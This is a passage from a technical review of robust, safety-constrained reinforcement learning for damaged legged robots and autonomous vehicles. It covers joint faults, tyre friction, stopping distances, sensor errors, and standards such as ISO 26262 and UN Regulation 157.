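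| Task | Trained on healthy robots | Trained with faults, no estimate | HealthNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Arm, picking up an object | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% |

The policies in the middle column were trained with the same faults, algorithm and budget as HealthNet's, so most of the gain comes from the health estimate and not from exposure to faults. Estimating each joint's health separately also matters, since a version with a single health value for the whole robot reached only 82 per cent of the full method's performance.

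These results are weaker evidence about wear than they appear. The degradation is gradual only in that a joint can be partly weak. Its health normally stays fixed throughout a run, and Zhang, Wang and Zuo leave degradation that changes over time to future work. The fault model for Go2 and Cassie is also unusual. It shrinks the distance between the joint's target angle and a default angle, but leaves the torque controller intact. A joint with a health of 0 therefore holds its default angle at full strength, much like a locked joint, whereas a leg with a dead motor would buckle.

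The method maximises expected reward, with no cost limit and no worst-case guarantee. It beat the policy trained on healthy robots in 84 per cent of conditions on Cassie and 82 per cent on the arm.

### Separate experts for failed legs

A robot can limp with one dead leg but has to drag itself if both hind legs fail. Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, argue that a single network struggles to learn such different ways of moving. Their policy processes observations in a shared network and then passes them to one of four smaller networks, called experts. The four experts are for a healthy robot, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg and two failed hind legs. A fault detector, trained in simulation where the true fault is known, uses the robot's recent motion to choose the expert. Turrisi and colleagues left out failures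 of a single right leg because they mirror those on the left.

In tests on 8,192 simulated Go2 robots, the four experts earned about the same reward as a single-network policy on healthy robots and more under every fault, by the widest margin when both hind legs had failed. Experts with 32 units in each layer roughly matched a single network with 128. This saves computation on the robot because only one expert runs at a time, although the four together contain more parameters than a single network of the same layer size.

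The drawback is that each expert trains only on robots with its own fault. With more than 16,384 simulated robots in total, each expert had about 4,096 to learn from, and its updates were still noisier than those of a single network. Training a separate expert for every pair of failed joints in a 12-joint robot would require 66 experts and, with the same number of robots per expert, about 270,000 simulated robots.

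Turrisi and colleagues also drove a real Go2 across rocks with a joystick. They then switched off both hind legs, and the robot pulled itself back over flat ground with its front legs. Finally, they restored one hind leg, and the robot crossed the rocks on three legs. This demonstration did not include a count of successes and failures.

Safety is again only part of the reward, and some of the safety terms disappear when the damage is severe. The policy loses reward if the robot's trunk touches the ground, but only while fewer than two legs have failed. With two failed hind legs, the robot can move only by dragging its trunk. If trunk contact were a cost with a fixed limit of zero, no policy could cross the room with that fault without breaking the limit.

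### Loss of power on a 68 kg robot

Small robots can often recover from a fault with quick corrective steps. Gravina and colleagues argue that this does not scale to heavier robots, which have more inertia and less spare torque. They therefore have Kyon's policy set the robot's stepping frequency as well as the target angles of its 12 joints.

In each 20-second training run, one joint loses strength at a random moment and stays weak. The first faults leave 25 per cent of the torque. Each time the robot follows its speed commands well enough without falling, the next fault in that joint leaves 1.25 percentage points less. A joint therefore loses all its torque only after at least 20 successes.

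During training, the critic receives a list of failed joints, but the policy does not. The policy condenses its last three readings from the robot's body into 32 numbers, and training pulls these towards 32 numbers that the critic computes from its fuller information. This way, the policy can learn to recognise a fault without producing an explicit diagnosis. The policy also receives a map of the ground around each foot.

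Gravina and colleagues tested the policies from five training runs, each on 1,024 simulated robots walking over stepped pyramids. They cut the power to a random joint after 5 seconds and followed each robot for another 20 seconds. Their full method came closest to a policy with direct access to information about the fault, and knee faults were generally the hardest. In training, two readings worked much better than one, but more than two added little.

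The robot often switched to walking on three legs when a knee failed, but when a hip motor failed, it could still use the affected leg for balance. Gravina and colleagues also compared the policy with one that chose only joint angles and had no reference rhythm for its steps. In tests on flat ground with a failed front knee, both switched to three legs, but the policy with the adjustable rhythm stepped more regularly and moved its working joints with lower accelerations. If this held in service, it would also put less strain on those joints.

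The real Kyon kept walking on flat ground after the torque of its rear left knee was cut in software. The test covered one joint on easy terrain, and the knee itself was mechanically sound.

The reward includes only a small direct penalty for falling. The policy receives 3.2 points a step for following the speed commands perfectly and loses 1 point if the robot's body hits the ground. A fall also ends the run, which is a stronger deterrent because, with the discount factor of 0.97, perfect tracking from then on would have been worth about 107 points. The policy therefore has a good reason to keep the robot upright, but nobody has specified how often it may fall, and training does not check whether it would stay within such a limit under the worst fault.

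### One policy for every fault, or an estimate of the fault

Without an estimate of the robot's fault, a policy must choose actions that are acceptable under every fault the robot might have. With one, the robot can walk normally when healthy and cautiously when damaged, but the estimate can be wrong. Suppose a knee needs 12 newton-metres of torque and its worn motor delivers 60 per cent of the torque commanded, so the correct command is 20. If the controller's estimate is still 100 per cent, it commands 12 and the motor delivers 7.2, so the leg may give way. If the estimate is 30 per cent, it commands 40 and the motor delivers 24, twice what the knee needs.

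HealthNet's policy learns how to respond to the estimate instead of dividing by it, so its errors may not be this simple. Choosing the wrong expert could be worse. If the detector mistook a healthy robot for one with two failed hind legs, control would pass to a network trained to drag the body along the ground.

In simulation, the estimator in *FT-WBC*, the controller for a Go2 with an arm, identified the faulty joint about 0.05 seconds, or two to three control steps, after the fault began. When a leg joint lost all its torque, the robot stayed upright in 81 per cent of trials on average, compared with 53 per cent without the estimator and 29 per cent with an earlier controller not designed for faults.

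Physical trials with *FT-WBC* also included a locked joint, although the robot had trained only with weak ones. The robot had to pick up an object from the floor and put it on a table, with 20 trials for each combination of fault and table height. With a locked joint, it stayed upright in 50 of 60 trials. At the greatest height, 90 cm, it stayed upright in 14 of 20 trials and placed the object in 9. The paper calls the survival result a guaranteed rate of 70 per cent, but with only 20 trials it is consistent with a true rate from about 46 to 88 per cent.

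Castan and Olivarez-Mendez give better evidence on late information in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*. They trained a simulated floating robot with eight thrusters to reach a position and stay there. The table gives the robot's success rate with four failed thrusters, both when the faults were present from the start and when they began a quarter of the way through the run. In every case, the critic knew the true faults during training.

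| Information the policy receives | Faults from the start | Faults during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation and the true faults, with memory | 82.4% | 75.5% |
| Current observation, with memory | 70.2% | 64.7% |
| Current observation, without memory | 66.4% | 61.0% |
| Current observation and a summary of the last 32 | 64.4% | 49.2% |

Success fell by 7 points when the thrusters failed during the run, even with instant and perfect information, so learning of the fault late cannot explain that loss. The policy with the 32-step summary lost 15 points, which Castan and Olivarez-Mendez attribute to the time the record takes to fill with evidence of the new fault. The network that produced this summary had random weights, so a trained estimator might recover faster.

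Training the summary to report the faults explicitly let an operator read the diagnosis, but the policy's success rate was 11 percentage points lower than that of the policy with memory and no explicit estimate. HealthNet's estimate appeared to improve performance, but neither the comparison policy nor its critic had fault information, so an informed critic might have provided some of the benefit without an estimate. In the thruster study, policies with memory but no informed critic succeeded in at most 4 per cent of runs with four faults.

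Some faults may also be hard to identify no matter how long the robot waits. A thruster stuck open pushes with the same force whatever the policy commands, and Castan and Olivarez-Mendez suspect that ordinary motion does not reveal this fault. The robot might have to make deliberate test movements, which could use up part of a safety budget.

A worst-case limit treats the estimator as part of the policy, so the limit must hold before the estimator recognises a fault and while any diagnosis is wrong. An uncertainty set containing only robots that start with faults would not cover a fall in the first tenth of a second after an actuator fails during operation.

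### What a safety limit would restrict

Work on cost limits for legged robots usually assumes that the motors are in good condition. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated Go2 with an arm to work on the Moon. It sets soft limits on body speed, foot slip, joint torque and joint speed. The joint limits are partly meant to make the actuators last longer. The hard limits cover tilting past 90 degrees, the force of each footfall, and contact with any part of the robot except its feet.

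At each step, training multiplies the present reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ, where

$$\delta=\max_i\ p_i\min\Big\{\frac{\text{excess over limit }i}{\text{largest excess seen}},\,1\Big\}$$

The ceiling p_i is 0.25 for a soft limit by the end of training, and 1 for a hard one. If a knee's torque exceeds its soft limit by half the largest excess seen, δ is 0.125 and the robot loses an eighth of its reward from that step onwards. A policy will still break the limit if doing so gains more reward than it loses, so Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe soft limits as strong preferences and not guarantees. Compared with unconstrained training, the limits cut the time spent over the soft limits by up to a factor of ten, and the robot never broke a hard limit in the tests. Training varied the ground's friction, the robot's mass and the response delay, but did not weaken any motors.

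*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) similarly limits foot force, joint torque, speed and acceleration, and knee or body collisions for the two-legged robot Bolt. The SPiDR trials did enforce a cost limit on a real four-legged robot, but its joints were healthy.

A walking robot can also be given a worst-case requirement. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines the worst case to include pushes of up to 50 newtons from any direction and at any point on the torso of a simulated Go2. A trial fails if a corner of the torso comes within 10 cm of the ground, and the learned safety controller prevented this in all 50 trials. For worn or failed actuators, the worst case would instead cover which joints are weak, how weak they are, when the fault begins and, for a locked joint, the angle at which it locks.

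Testing alone cannot cover that range, because twelve joints with five possible health values each have about 244 million combinations. Zhang, Wang and Zuo tested 1,840 of them on each Go2 task. A rectangular uncertainty set would make the calculation easier but would let the weakness jump between joints.

The limits must also allow at least one action that the damaged robot can perform. Kyon weighs about 667 newtons. When it trots on two legs at a time, each supporting foot carries about 334 newtons on average, but in its three-legged gait one foot sometimes carries the full weight. A foot-force limit based on the healthy trot could therefore forbid the gait that keeps the damaged robot upright. Engineers could set a higher limit for a damaged robot, provided its parts can bear the load, or require it to stop.

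### Wear on real machines

In the hardware tests on Go2 and Kyon, researchers created the faults by switching off, weakening or locking joints. Evidence of actual wear comes from small durability tests, often on experimental designs.

In *Design and Characterization of 3D Printed, Open-Source Actuators for Legged Locomotion* (2022), two plastic-geared actuators ran for 57 hours under loads that imitated walking, the equivalent of about 420,000 strides, and neither failed. Their efficiency fell by 3.5 per cent over the first 8 to 10 hours, possibly because of plastic dust in the gears, but later recovered almost fully. The backlash grew steadily, by about 0.00025 radians an hour. At the knee of a leg 435 mm long, that rate would add about 10 mm of play after 90 hours. *StaccaToe* (2024), which describes a one-legged robot of that size, cites earlier work in which about 10 mm of error in body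 position was acceptable.

Motor effectiveness fell and then recovered while backlash only increased, so a single health value that falls with age does not describe the joint's condition. A policy that estimates only strength could treat the joint as healthy while its position errors grew.

Wear can also change a robot's shape. In *OpenRoACH* (2019), a small six-legged robot walked on a treadmill for more than 24 hours, after which its average body height had fallen by 16 to 27 per cent and its front tended to point down. In a separate five-hour test with reinforced legs, the motors drew less power over time, perhaps because the flexible joints had loosened. The tendon-driven arm in *Safe & Accurate at Speed with Tendons* (2023) showed no significant wear after about 25 days of testing.

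Lee and colleagues compared a new Piper robot arm with one that had been in use for a year. The average mismatch between commanded and actual motion, on a normalised scale, was 32.9 per cent on the new arm and 35.0 per cent on the used one. One policy succeeded in 43 per cent of tasks on both arms, while a second succeeded in 40 per cent on the new arm and 38 per cent on the used one. Simulated wear in every joint had a far larger effect in RoboStress, where it cut the success rate of the first type of policy from 97 to 29.5 per cent.

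The comparison on real arms does not show that a year of use is harmless. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each policy with demonstrations from the arm on which they tested it, so the policy for the old arm had already learned from worn equipment. To measure the effect of wear, they would have had to train a policy on the new arm and test it on the old one. Even that test could not separate wear from ordinary differences between two machines, because they had only one arm of each age. They built a simulator because they consider it impractical to assemble a large fleet of robots with varied histories. But simulating a year of wear still requires measuring how much friction and backlash a year of work adds to machines in service.

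## Road vehicles: tyres, brakes, sensors and traffic

A car's dynamics can change much faster than a walking robot's. A robot's worn knee joint stays worn, but a road can go from dry to slippery with wet leaves and back to dry within a minute. Other drivers also react to what the car does. Researchers use the same mathematics as for robots, but they choose different cost functions and prepare for different changes.

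### Driving as a constrained problem

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical formulation for a car turning left across oncoming traffic. The policy observes the car's own speed and heading, and the distance, direction and relative speed of the six nearest vehicles. Its action is an acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². The reward at each step is the car's speed as a fraction of the 15 m/s maximum, minus 1 if there is a collision. The cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

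With that reward alone, a collision cancels out just one step at full speed, plus whatever the car would have earned if the collision had not ended the run. A separate limit on the cost is therefore useful. But once a policy rarely crashes, the cost is almost always 0 and training learns little from it. Many researchers prefer quantities that get worse before a crash happens:

- **Time to collision** is the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed. Xia, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision*, use it as their measure of safety.
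- **Required deceleration** is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. It is the weakest braking that would still avoid a crash.
- **Lane departure** is usually the distance from the lane's centre. *CRLLK* (2025) treats lane keeping as a constrained problem, so that training sets the weights and engineers don't have to retune them for each road.
- **Loss of stability** shows up as a high yaw rate (how fast the car rotates) or a large sideslip angle (the angle between where the car points and where it travels). *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) gives each of these a cost and its own multiplier.

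Two cars with the same time to collision can need different decelerations to stop in time. A car approaching a stationary obstacle 30 m away at 10 m/s has 3 seconds to collision, and so does a car approaching one 60 m away at 20 m/s. The slower car needs to brake at 1.7 m/s² and the faster one at 3.3 m/s². On packed snow that allows at most 2.9 m/s², only the slower car can stop in time. A limit on time to collision that works on dry roads can therefore fail on snow, even if the policy stays within it until the last few seconds.

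Engineers also have to decide whether the limit applies to a whole trip or to every moment. *Brain-SAD* (2026) argues that methods that apply the limit at every moment tend to choose similar actions in scenes that need different amounts of caution. It proposes a limit that changes with the situation.

### What changes on the road

| Change | Effect | Where it enters the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, ice or worn tyres | Less force for braking and turning | Dynamics |
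| Weak or slow brakes | Less deceleration, or a delay before it starts | Dynamics |
| Play in the steering | Small commands have no effect | Dynamics |
| Heavy load | The same brake force slows the car less | Dynamics |
| Dirt, glare or a failed sensor | Missing or misplaced vehicles | Observation |
| More aggressive drivers | Gaps close faster than in training | Dynamics |

Loss of grip affects steering and braking together. *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) explains this with the *friction circle*. A tyre's braking and turning forces act at right angles, and their vector sum cannot exceed μF, where μ is the coefficient of friction and F is the load pressing the tyre onto the road. Using more force for turning therefore leaves less force available for braking.

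For example, a car that takes a bend of 133 m radius at 20 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². With μ = 0.8 the tyres can provide 7.8 m/s² in total, which leaves 7.3 m/s² for braking. With μ = 0.4 they can provide 3.9 m/s², which leaves 2.5 m/s². Halving the grip therefore cuts the available braking by almost two thirds. A policy that learned on dry bends may have far less margin on wet bends than its experience on wet straight roads would suggest.

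### Stopping within 40 metres

A straight road is enough to show what a worst-case limit costs. Ignoring reaction time, a car with full use of its tyres stops from speed v in

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where g is 9.81 m/s². If the car can see only d metres of clear road, its highest safe speed is √(2μgd).

| Friction | Distance to stop from 20 m/s | Safe speed with 40 m of clear road |
|---|---|---|
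| 0.8 (dry) | 25 m | 25.1 m/s |
| 0.6 | 34 m | 21.7 m/s |
| 0.4 (slippery) | 51 m | 17.7 m/s |
| 0.2 (icy) | 102 m | 12.5 m/s |

If the uncertainty set contains every friction from 0.4 to 0.8, a policy that cannot tell which one applies has to drive at 17.7 m/s even on dry roads, 29 per cent slower than necessary. This loss of speed is the policy's conservatism. Extending the set to ice lowers the speed to 12.5 m/s, half the 25.1 m/s possible on dry roads. But if the policy ignores the risk and the car enters the 40 m at 25.1 m/s with a friction of 0.4, the car is still moving at 17.7 m/s when it reaches the obstacle.

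Weak brakes lengthen the stopping distance only on roads with enough grip. If wear limits deceleration to 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s on a dry road. On the slippery road, the tyres slide at 3.9 m/s², so the weak brakes make no difference. A speed that is safe at a friction of 0.4 is therefore also safe with these brakes on every road in the set. Load barely affects stopping when the tyres are the limit, because a heavier car also presses harder on the road, but with the weak brakes, 25 per cent more mass cuts the deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s². Brakes that respond slowly add to the stopping distance whatever the other problems are, by 2 m for every tenth of a second of delay at 20 m/s.

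In the formula, fog or dirt that cuts the clear view from 40 m to 20 m lowers the safe speed exactly as much as halving the tyres' grip. But the car must detect that its view is shorter. If a dirty camera still reports 40 m of empty road, the calculated speed doesn't change.

### What a friction estimate buys back

A car that can estimate friction doesn't always have to drive as if it were on the worst road in the set. Suppose the estimate is always within 0.1 of the true value. If the estimate is 0.8, the true friction is at least 0.7 and the car can drive at 23.4 m/s, which recovers 5.7 of the 7.3 m/s lost under the worst-case policy. If the estimate is 0.5, the true friction may be 0.4, so the car can go no faster than under the worst-case policy.

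Published errors are usually averages, which are less useful than a maximum. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) lists an error of 0.019 for one deep-learning method. If this were the largest possible error, a car with a friction reading of 0.8 could drive at 24.8 m/s. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, the car needs a margin of 0.155 so that at most one reading in a thousand overestimates friction by more than the margin, and it has to slow to 22.5 m/s. For one in a million, the speed is about 21.0 m/s, but that figure depends on the far tail of the distribution, which few experiments measure. The paper's own ground truth came from 45 trials in which the researchers pulled a small vehicle with a force gauge until it slipped, on surfaces that included cardboard, acrylic and tile.

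An estimate based on how the tyres respond also describes only the road under the car, but a safe speed depends on the road ahead. If the car enters the 40 m at 23.4 m/s and the friction drops from 0.8 to 0.4 halfway, it hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s, even though the estimate was correct when the driver or policy chose the speed. Cameras can show the road further ahead. *AnyNav* (2025) learns to predict friction from images for off-road driving and calculates the highest speed at which the vehicle can turn on each kind of ground without drifting.

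### Simulated tests with less grip

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneFactory*, built a simulator with road layouts from Waymo's driving data, detailed vehicle physics and a model that converts water depth and road surface into friction. They trained one policy only on dry roads. They trained another with a tenth of the simulated worlds wet, and gave it the water depth and surface type as inputs. They tested both on 64 new layouts with 624 vehicles.

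| Road | Policy | Collision rate | Average peak required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (friction 1.1) | Dry training only | 6.3% | 50.2 m/s² |
| Dry (friction 1.1) | Knows the weather | 5.1% | 37.1 m/s² |
| Wet (friction 0.86) | Dry training only | 6.3% | 58.7 m/s² |
| Wet (friction 0.86) | Knows the weather | 5.9% | 27.8 m/s² |

The paper's abstract features the drop from 58.7 to 27.8 m/s², but tyres on that wet road can provide only about 8.4 m/s², so both averages are far beyond what any car could achieve. The measure grows without limit as the gap to another vehicle approaches zero, so a few contacts or near misses can dominate the average. The difference in wet collisions, 5.9 against 6.3 per cent, amounts to about two vehicles.

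Zhu and colleagues call the experiment a negative result and attribute it to too little wet training and a coarse measure. The test was probably also too mild. The dry-trained policy crashed no more often on the wet road than on the dry one, which left little for robust training to improve. Friction is also uniform within each simulated world, so the simulator cannot reproduce a slippery patch halfway through a stop.

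When Zhu and colleagues trained a policy with a simple model that had no sideways tyre slip or suspension, and then tested it with the detailed physics, its collision rate rose from 3.4 to 14.7 per cent and the share of vehicles that reached their goal fell from 100 to 47.3 per cent. For these policies, this mismatch did far more harm than getting the wet friction slightly wrong.

In *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, Jalal Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Kamali Iglie (2025) trained lane-keeping policies for snow in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained with a friction of 0.6, artificial snowflakes and missing lane markings. An opponent also altered each command, so the car executed 90 per cent of the policy's action plus 10 per cent of the opponent's. If the policy brakes fully while the opponent accelerates fully, the car gets 80 per cent braking, so the opponent roughly simulates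 a weak actuator.

On 50 random routes with a friction of 0.5, the typical distance from the lane centre was 0.42 m for a standard algorithm and 0.34 m for the same algorithm trained with the opponent. Adding memory reduced it to 0.27 m, and a network that works directly from camera images reached 0.23 m. Jalal Aghdasian and colleagues did not report collisions or lane departures, so a policy with a small average distance could still occasionally slide into the next lane. They also set no cost limit. Because they reported no results at the training friction, readers cannot separate the effect of losing grip from how well each policy steers in general.

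### Simulated tests with faulty observations

Faulty sensors raised collision rates much more clearly. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2025) simulated four connected cars merging from a slip road. Faults shifted one randomly chosen car's readings of a neighbour's position and speed, and a learned opponent chose the size of the error. Each car had a neural network with memory that looked for implausible jumps in the data and estimated the true values.

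The cars collided in 11.3 per cent of runs without faults, partly because the researchers deliberately made the task hard by setting tight gaps and varying the starting speeds. With faults, the rate was 22.9 per cent for a standard method and 12.5 per cent for the full fault-tolerant method. The fault detector caught 95.8 per cent of the faulty observations and raised very few false alarms. Its corrections reduced the average position error from 9.1 m to 3.4 m, which is still most of a car's length.

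Another test by Shi and colleagues shows why the opponent's goal matters. They trained a standard policy with random faults, froze it, and then trained an opponent to lower the policy's reward. The reward fell sharply, but the collision rate also fell, from 21.2 to 18.4 per cent, because the opponent found it easier to slow traffic than to cause crashes.

Fan and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the opponent only for collisions. Their method, IGCARL, also lets the opponent plan a series of small errors over several steps. The driving policy must keep the predicted collision cost low when the observations are correct, and the errors must not change its action by much. In SUMO, a traffic simulator, they compared IGCARL with six other methods over 200 runs of the left turn. The table gives collision rates for four of the methods as the permitted size of the errors grows.

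| Method | No errors | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (SAC) | 0% | 0.6% | 64.6% | 93.5% |
| SAC with a cost limit | 0% | 1.4% | 83.3% | 92.3% |
| DARRL, an earlier robust method with constraints | 1.5% | 2.5% | 42.8% | 31.8% |
| IGCARL | 0% | 4.0% | 25.5% | 12.8% |

The second row is the clearest evidence in this group that an ordinary cost limit does not hold under new conditions. The policy had no collisions with correct observations but crashed in more than nine in ten runs under the strongest attack. Robust training helped a lot, although IGCARL did slightly worse than the other three methods against the smallest errors.

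Even so, IGCARL does not enforce a worst-case limit on collisions. Its collision limit applies only when observations are correct. Under attack, the policy relies on keeping its actions close to those it would take with correct observations. The training threshold was 0.01, but the collision rate under the strongest attack was 12.8 per cent. That attack may not be the worst possible. An opponent with a budget of 0.05 can make every error available to one with a budget of 0.03, so it should do at least as much harm to the same policy. Yet both robust methods crashed less often at 0.05. Either the two budgets were tested on different policies or the opponent missed more harmful attacks.

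*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) tests a driving agent in the CARLA simulator with up to five failed sensors. The agent uses the gap between predicted and actual readings to decide which sensors to ignore.

None of these driving tests included a worn brake or a jammed steering rack. The opponent that altered commands on snowy roads came closest to simulating such a fault, but it could change its interference at every step.

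### Tests on real vehicles

The physical tests mostly use small model cars. Ilie and colleagues studied what a car should do after it starts to slide. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to prevent a slide, but it helps less once one has begun. The researchers trained a policy to race in simulation, where it learned to drift through bends, and then retrained it to recover as fast as possible. A car counts as recovered when its steering angle, heading error, distance from the path, sideslip and yaw rate, and the rates of change of both sideslip and yaw rate, are all within set bounds.

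In simulation, the policy recovered from nearly three times as many of the 294 starting states as a conventional path-tracking controller. It also outperformed a policy trained only to recover. The researchers then made 179 runs on a real one-tenth-scale car, starting from three kinds of slide. The policy did better than the path tracker in all three, and in a hard one it recovered half the time, while the path tracker never did. The policy minimises recovery time and has no constraint such as a maximum failure rate, so these results measure only how well it recovers.

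After fine-tuning the policies on real driving data, Jalal Aghdasian and colleagues also drove a small robot car over oil patches and artificial snow on a track of tatami mats. They describe the better policy as steadier but give no measurements. *CRLLK* demonstrates its constrained lane keeping on three courses with a Duckiebot, a small teaching robot. Among these model vehicles, the race car in the SPiDR trials provides the best evidence about safety limits, because the researchers measured its constraint cost and compared it with a preset limit.

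Full-size cars have problems that these tests leave out. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that many studies in CARLA take the route from the simulator's internal waypoints, so the policy never has to find the road with its own sensors. It also notes that some real prototypes lack a rear-facing camera or have a steering dead zone, where small commands do nothing.

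### A fleet with a limit on unfair service

A worst-case limit in transport can concern fair access to a service instead of crashes. *A Robust and Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Electric Vehicle Rebalancing Method* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies the full RCMDP formulation to a fleet of electric taxis. Its method, ROCOMA, divides a city into regions, and a policy in each region decides what share of its empty cars and of its low-battery cars to send to each neighbouring region. The reward is the negative of the distance those cars travel, and the limit requires fair access to cars and chargers across the city.

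The fairness score compares each region's ratio of requests to empty cars with the ratio for the whole city, adds up the absolute differences and makes the total negative. For example, suppose one region has 10 requests and 10 empty cars while another has 10 requests and 5 empty cars. Their ratios are 1 and 2, the city's is 1.33, and the score is −(0.33 + 0.67) = −1. Chargers have a similar score. The uncertainty set is a contamination set with δ = 0.05, so at every step there is a 5 per cent chance that supply and demand change arbitrarily.

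He et al. built a simulator from real electric-taxi data and changed some of its settings, such as how ride requests arise, between training and testing. The fairness score had to stay above −500 over a test period.

| Method | Distance driven to rebalance | Fairness | Requests served |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rebalancing | None | −4,318 | 66.9% |
| Standard multi-agent learning | 194,000 | −680 | 85.1% |
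| Conventional optimiser with the same limit | 188,000 | −383 | 93.1% |
| Equal shares to each neighbouring region | 215,000 | −409 | 99.7% |
| ROCOMA | 206,000 | −292 | 99.8% |

ROCOMA stayed well within the limit. According to the body of the paper, it drove 19.6 per cent less and scored 75.8 per cent better on fairness than a version that had the same limit but ignored uncertainty (the abstract swaps the two figures). This comparison is the study's most direct evidence that robustness helps to keep a limit.

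The rest of the table is less favourable to ROCOMA. The conventional optimiser did best on the stated aim of driving as little as possible while meeting the limit, with 9 per cent less driving than ROCOMA. Sending equal shares of cars everywhere, which needs no learning, also met the limit and served almost as many passengers as ROCOMA. ROCOMA's advantage over that simple rule is that it kept service high with somewhat less driving, but the constraint did not require high service.

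An average limit suits this problem because a good hour can make up for a bad one, but it can hide persistent unfairness. The score adds up differences over regions and time, so small shortages that shift between regions could produce the same total as a daily shortage in one region.

### How vehicle safety engineering handles the same changes

Car makers already have methods for handling faults and difficult conditions, but these methods divide up the problems differently than an uncertainty set does. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation.

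| Event | In an RCMDP | In safety engineering |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty controller delivers half the brake force | Changed dynamics | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun blinds a working camera | Wrong observation | ISO 21448 |
| Wet leaves halve the grip | Changed dynamics | ISO 21448 |
| Tyres and brake pads wear down | Changed dynamics | Mainly maintenance and inspection |

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the driving situation occurs and how well people could control the outcome. A worst-case cost ignores frequency. A condition in the uncertainty set counts fully whether it occurs every week or once in ten years, so someone has to decide which conditions are common or serious enough to include. The standard also sets targets for random hardware failures, with fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation for the most demanding class of hazard.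 Engineers usually reach such rates with duplicate parts and self-checks, which policy training cannot replace.

ISO 21448 deals more directly with conditions missing from the uncertainty set. Under this standard, developers should look for hazardous situations they don't yet know about, through analysis, testing and monitoring of cars in use. They could add each new situation they find to the set, then retrain or retest the policy.

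If a fault leaves the car unable to continue safely, it should reach a *minimal risk condition*, usually a stop in a stable position where the risk of a crash is as low as circumstances allow. In an RCMDP, this is the fallback when no feasible policy can finish the trip. A stationary car in a motorway lane can itself cause a crash, so the RCMDP needs a cost that depends on where and how the car stops. The remaining brakes and sensors must also be good enough to carry out the manoeuvre.

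### The UN rules and degraded sensing

UN Regulation No. 157, which sets requirements for automated lane keeping, came into force in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The regulation requires the car to adapt its speed to the weather and to have a strategy for conditions that shorten its sensors' range. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car has to slow down and stop, normally by braking at no more than 4 m/s². Braking at 4 m/s² needs about all the grip available on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4.

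The regulation also specifies when the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in. Leaving aside some conditions about how visible the manoeuvre is, it must do so if the time to collision exceeds

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6}+0.35\ \text{seconds}$$

where v_rel is the closing speed in m/s. The 6 is a braking rate in m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for the system's response. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this gives 1.18 seconds. With a friction of 0.4, the tyres can provide only 3.9 m/s² and the car would need 1.63 seconds. A car that passes this test on a dry track could therefore hit the same vehicle on a slippery road, unless it had already slowed down or left a larger gap.

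The UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft of a broader regulation for automated driving systems in January 2026. The draft puts more weight on audits, monitoring after sale and the manufacturer's overall argument that the system is safe. A worst-case training result could be one piece of evidence in that argument, if the manufacturer can justify the uncertainty set.

Regulators have also had to deal with sensors that work poorly in ordinary weather and light. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas with the company's "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance system. It followed four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. The agency set out to assess whether the system could detect such conditions and respond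 appropriately. The dirty camera in the braking example presents the same difficulty, because a car can easily slow down when its view is short but must first detect that it is.

### What an average cannot show about rare crashes

Suppose a regulator will accept one serious crash in a million trips. A developer can write that as a limit on the expected cost, but showing that a policy meets it is much harder. If a policy completes n independent trips without a crash, the highest crash rate consistent with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/n. IGCARL's perfect score in 200 simulated runs without errors is therefore consistent with a crash rate of up to 1.5 per cent. To support a rate of one in a million, the developer would need about three million trips without a crash under each condition in the uncertainty set. The learned cost estimate cannot replace these trips, because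 an estimate that is off by 0.01 is too inaccurate to check a limit of 0.000001.

An expected cost can also hide one dangerous condition, as the average did with the worn warehouse robot. If a car crashes once in 1,000 trips on ice and never otherwise, and 1 per cent of trips are icy, it averages one crash in 100,000 trips. A worst-case limit reveals the danger on icy roads if the uncertainty set includes them. But if every collision has a cost of 1, a scrape in a car park still counts the same as a crash at 20 m/s.

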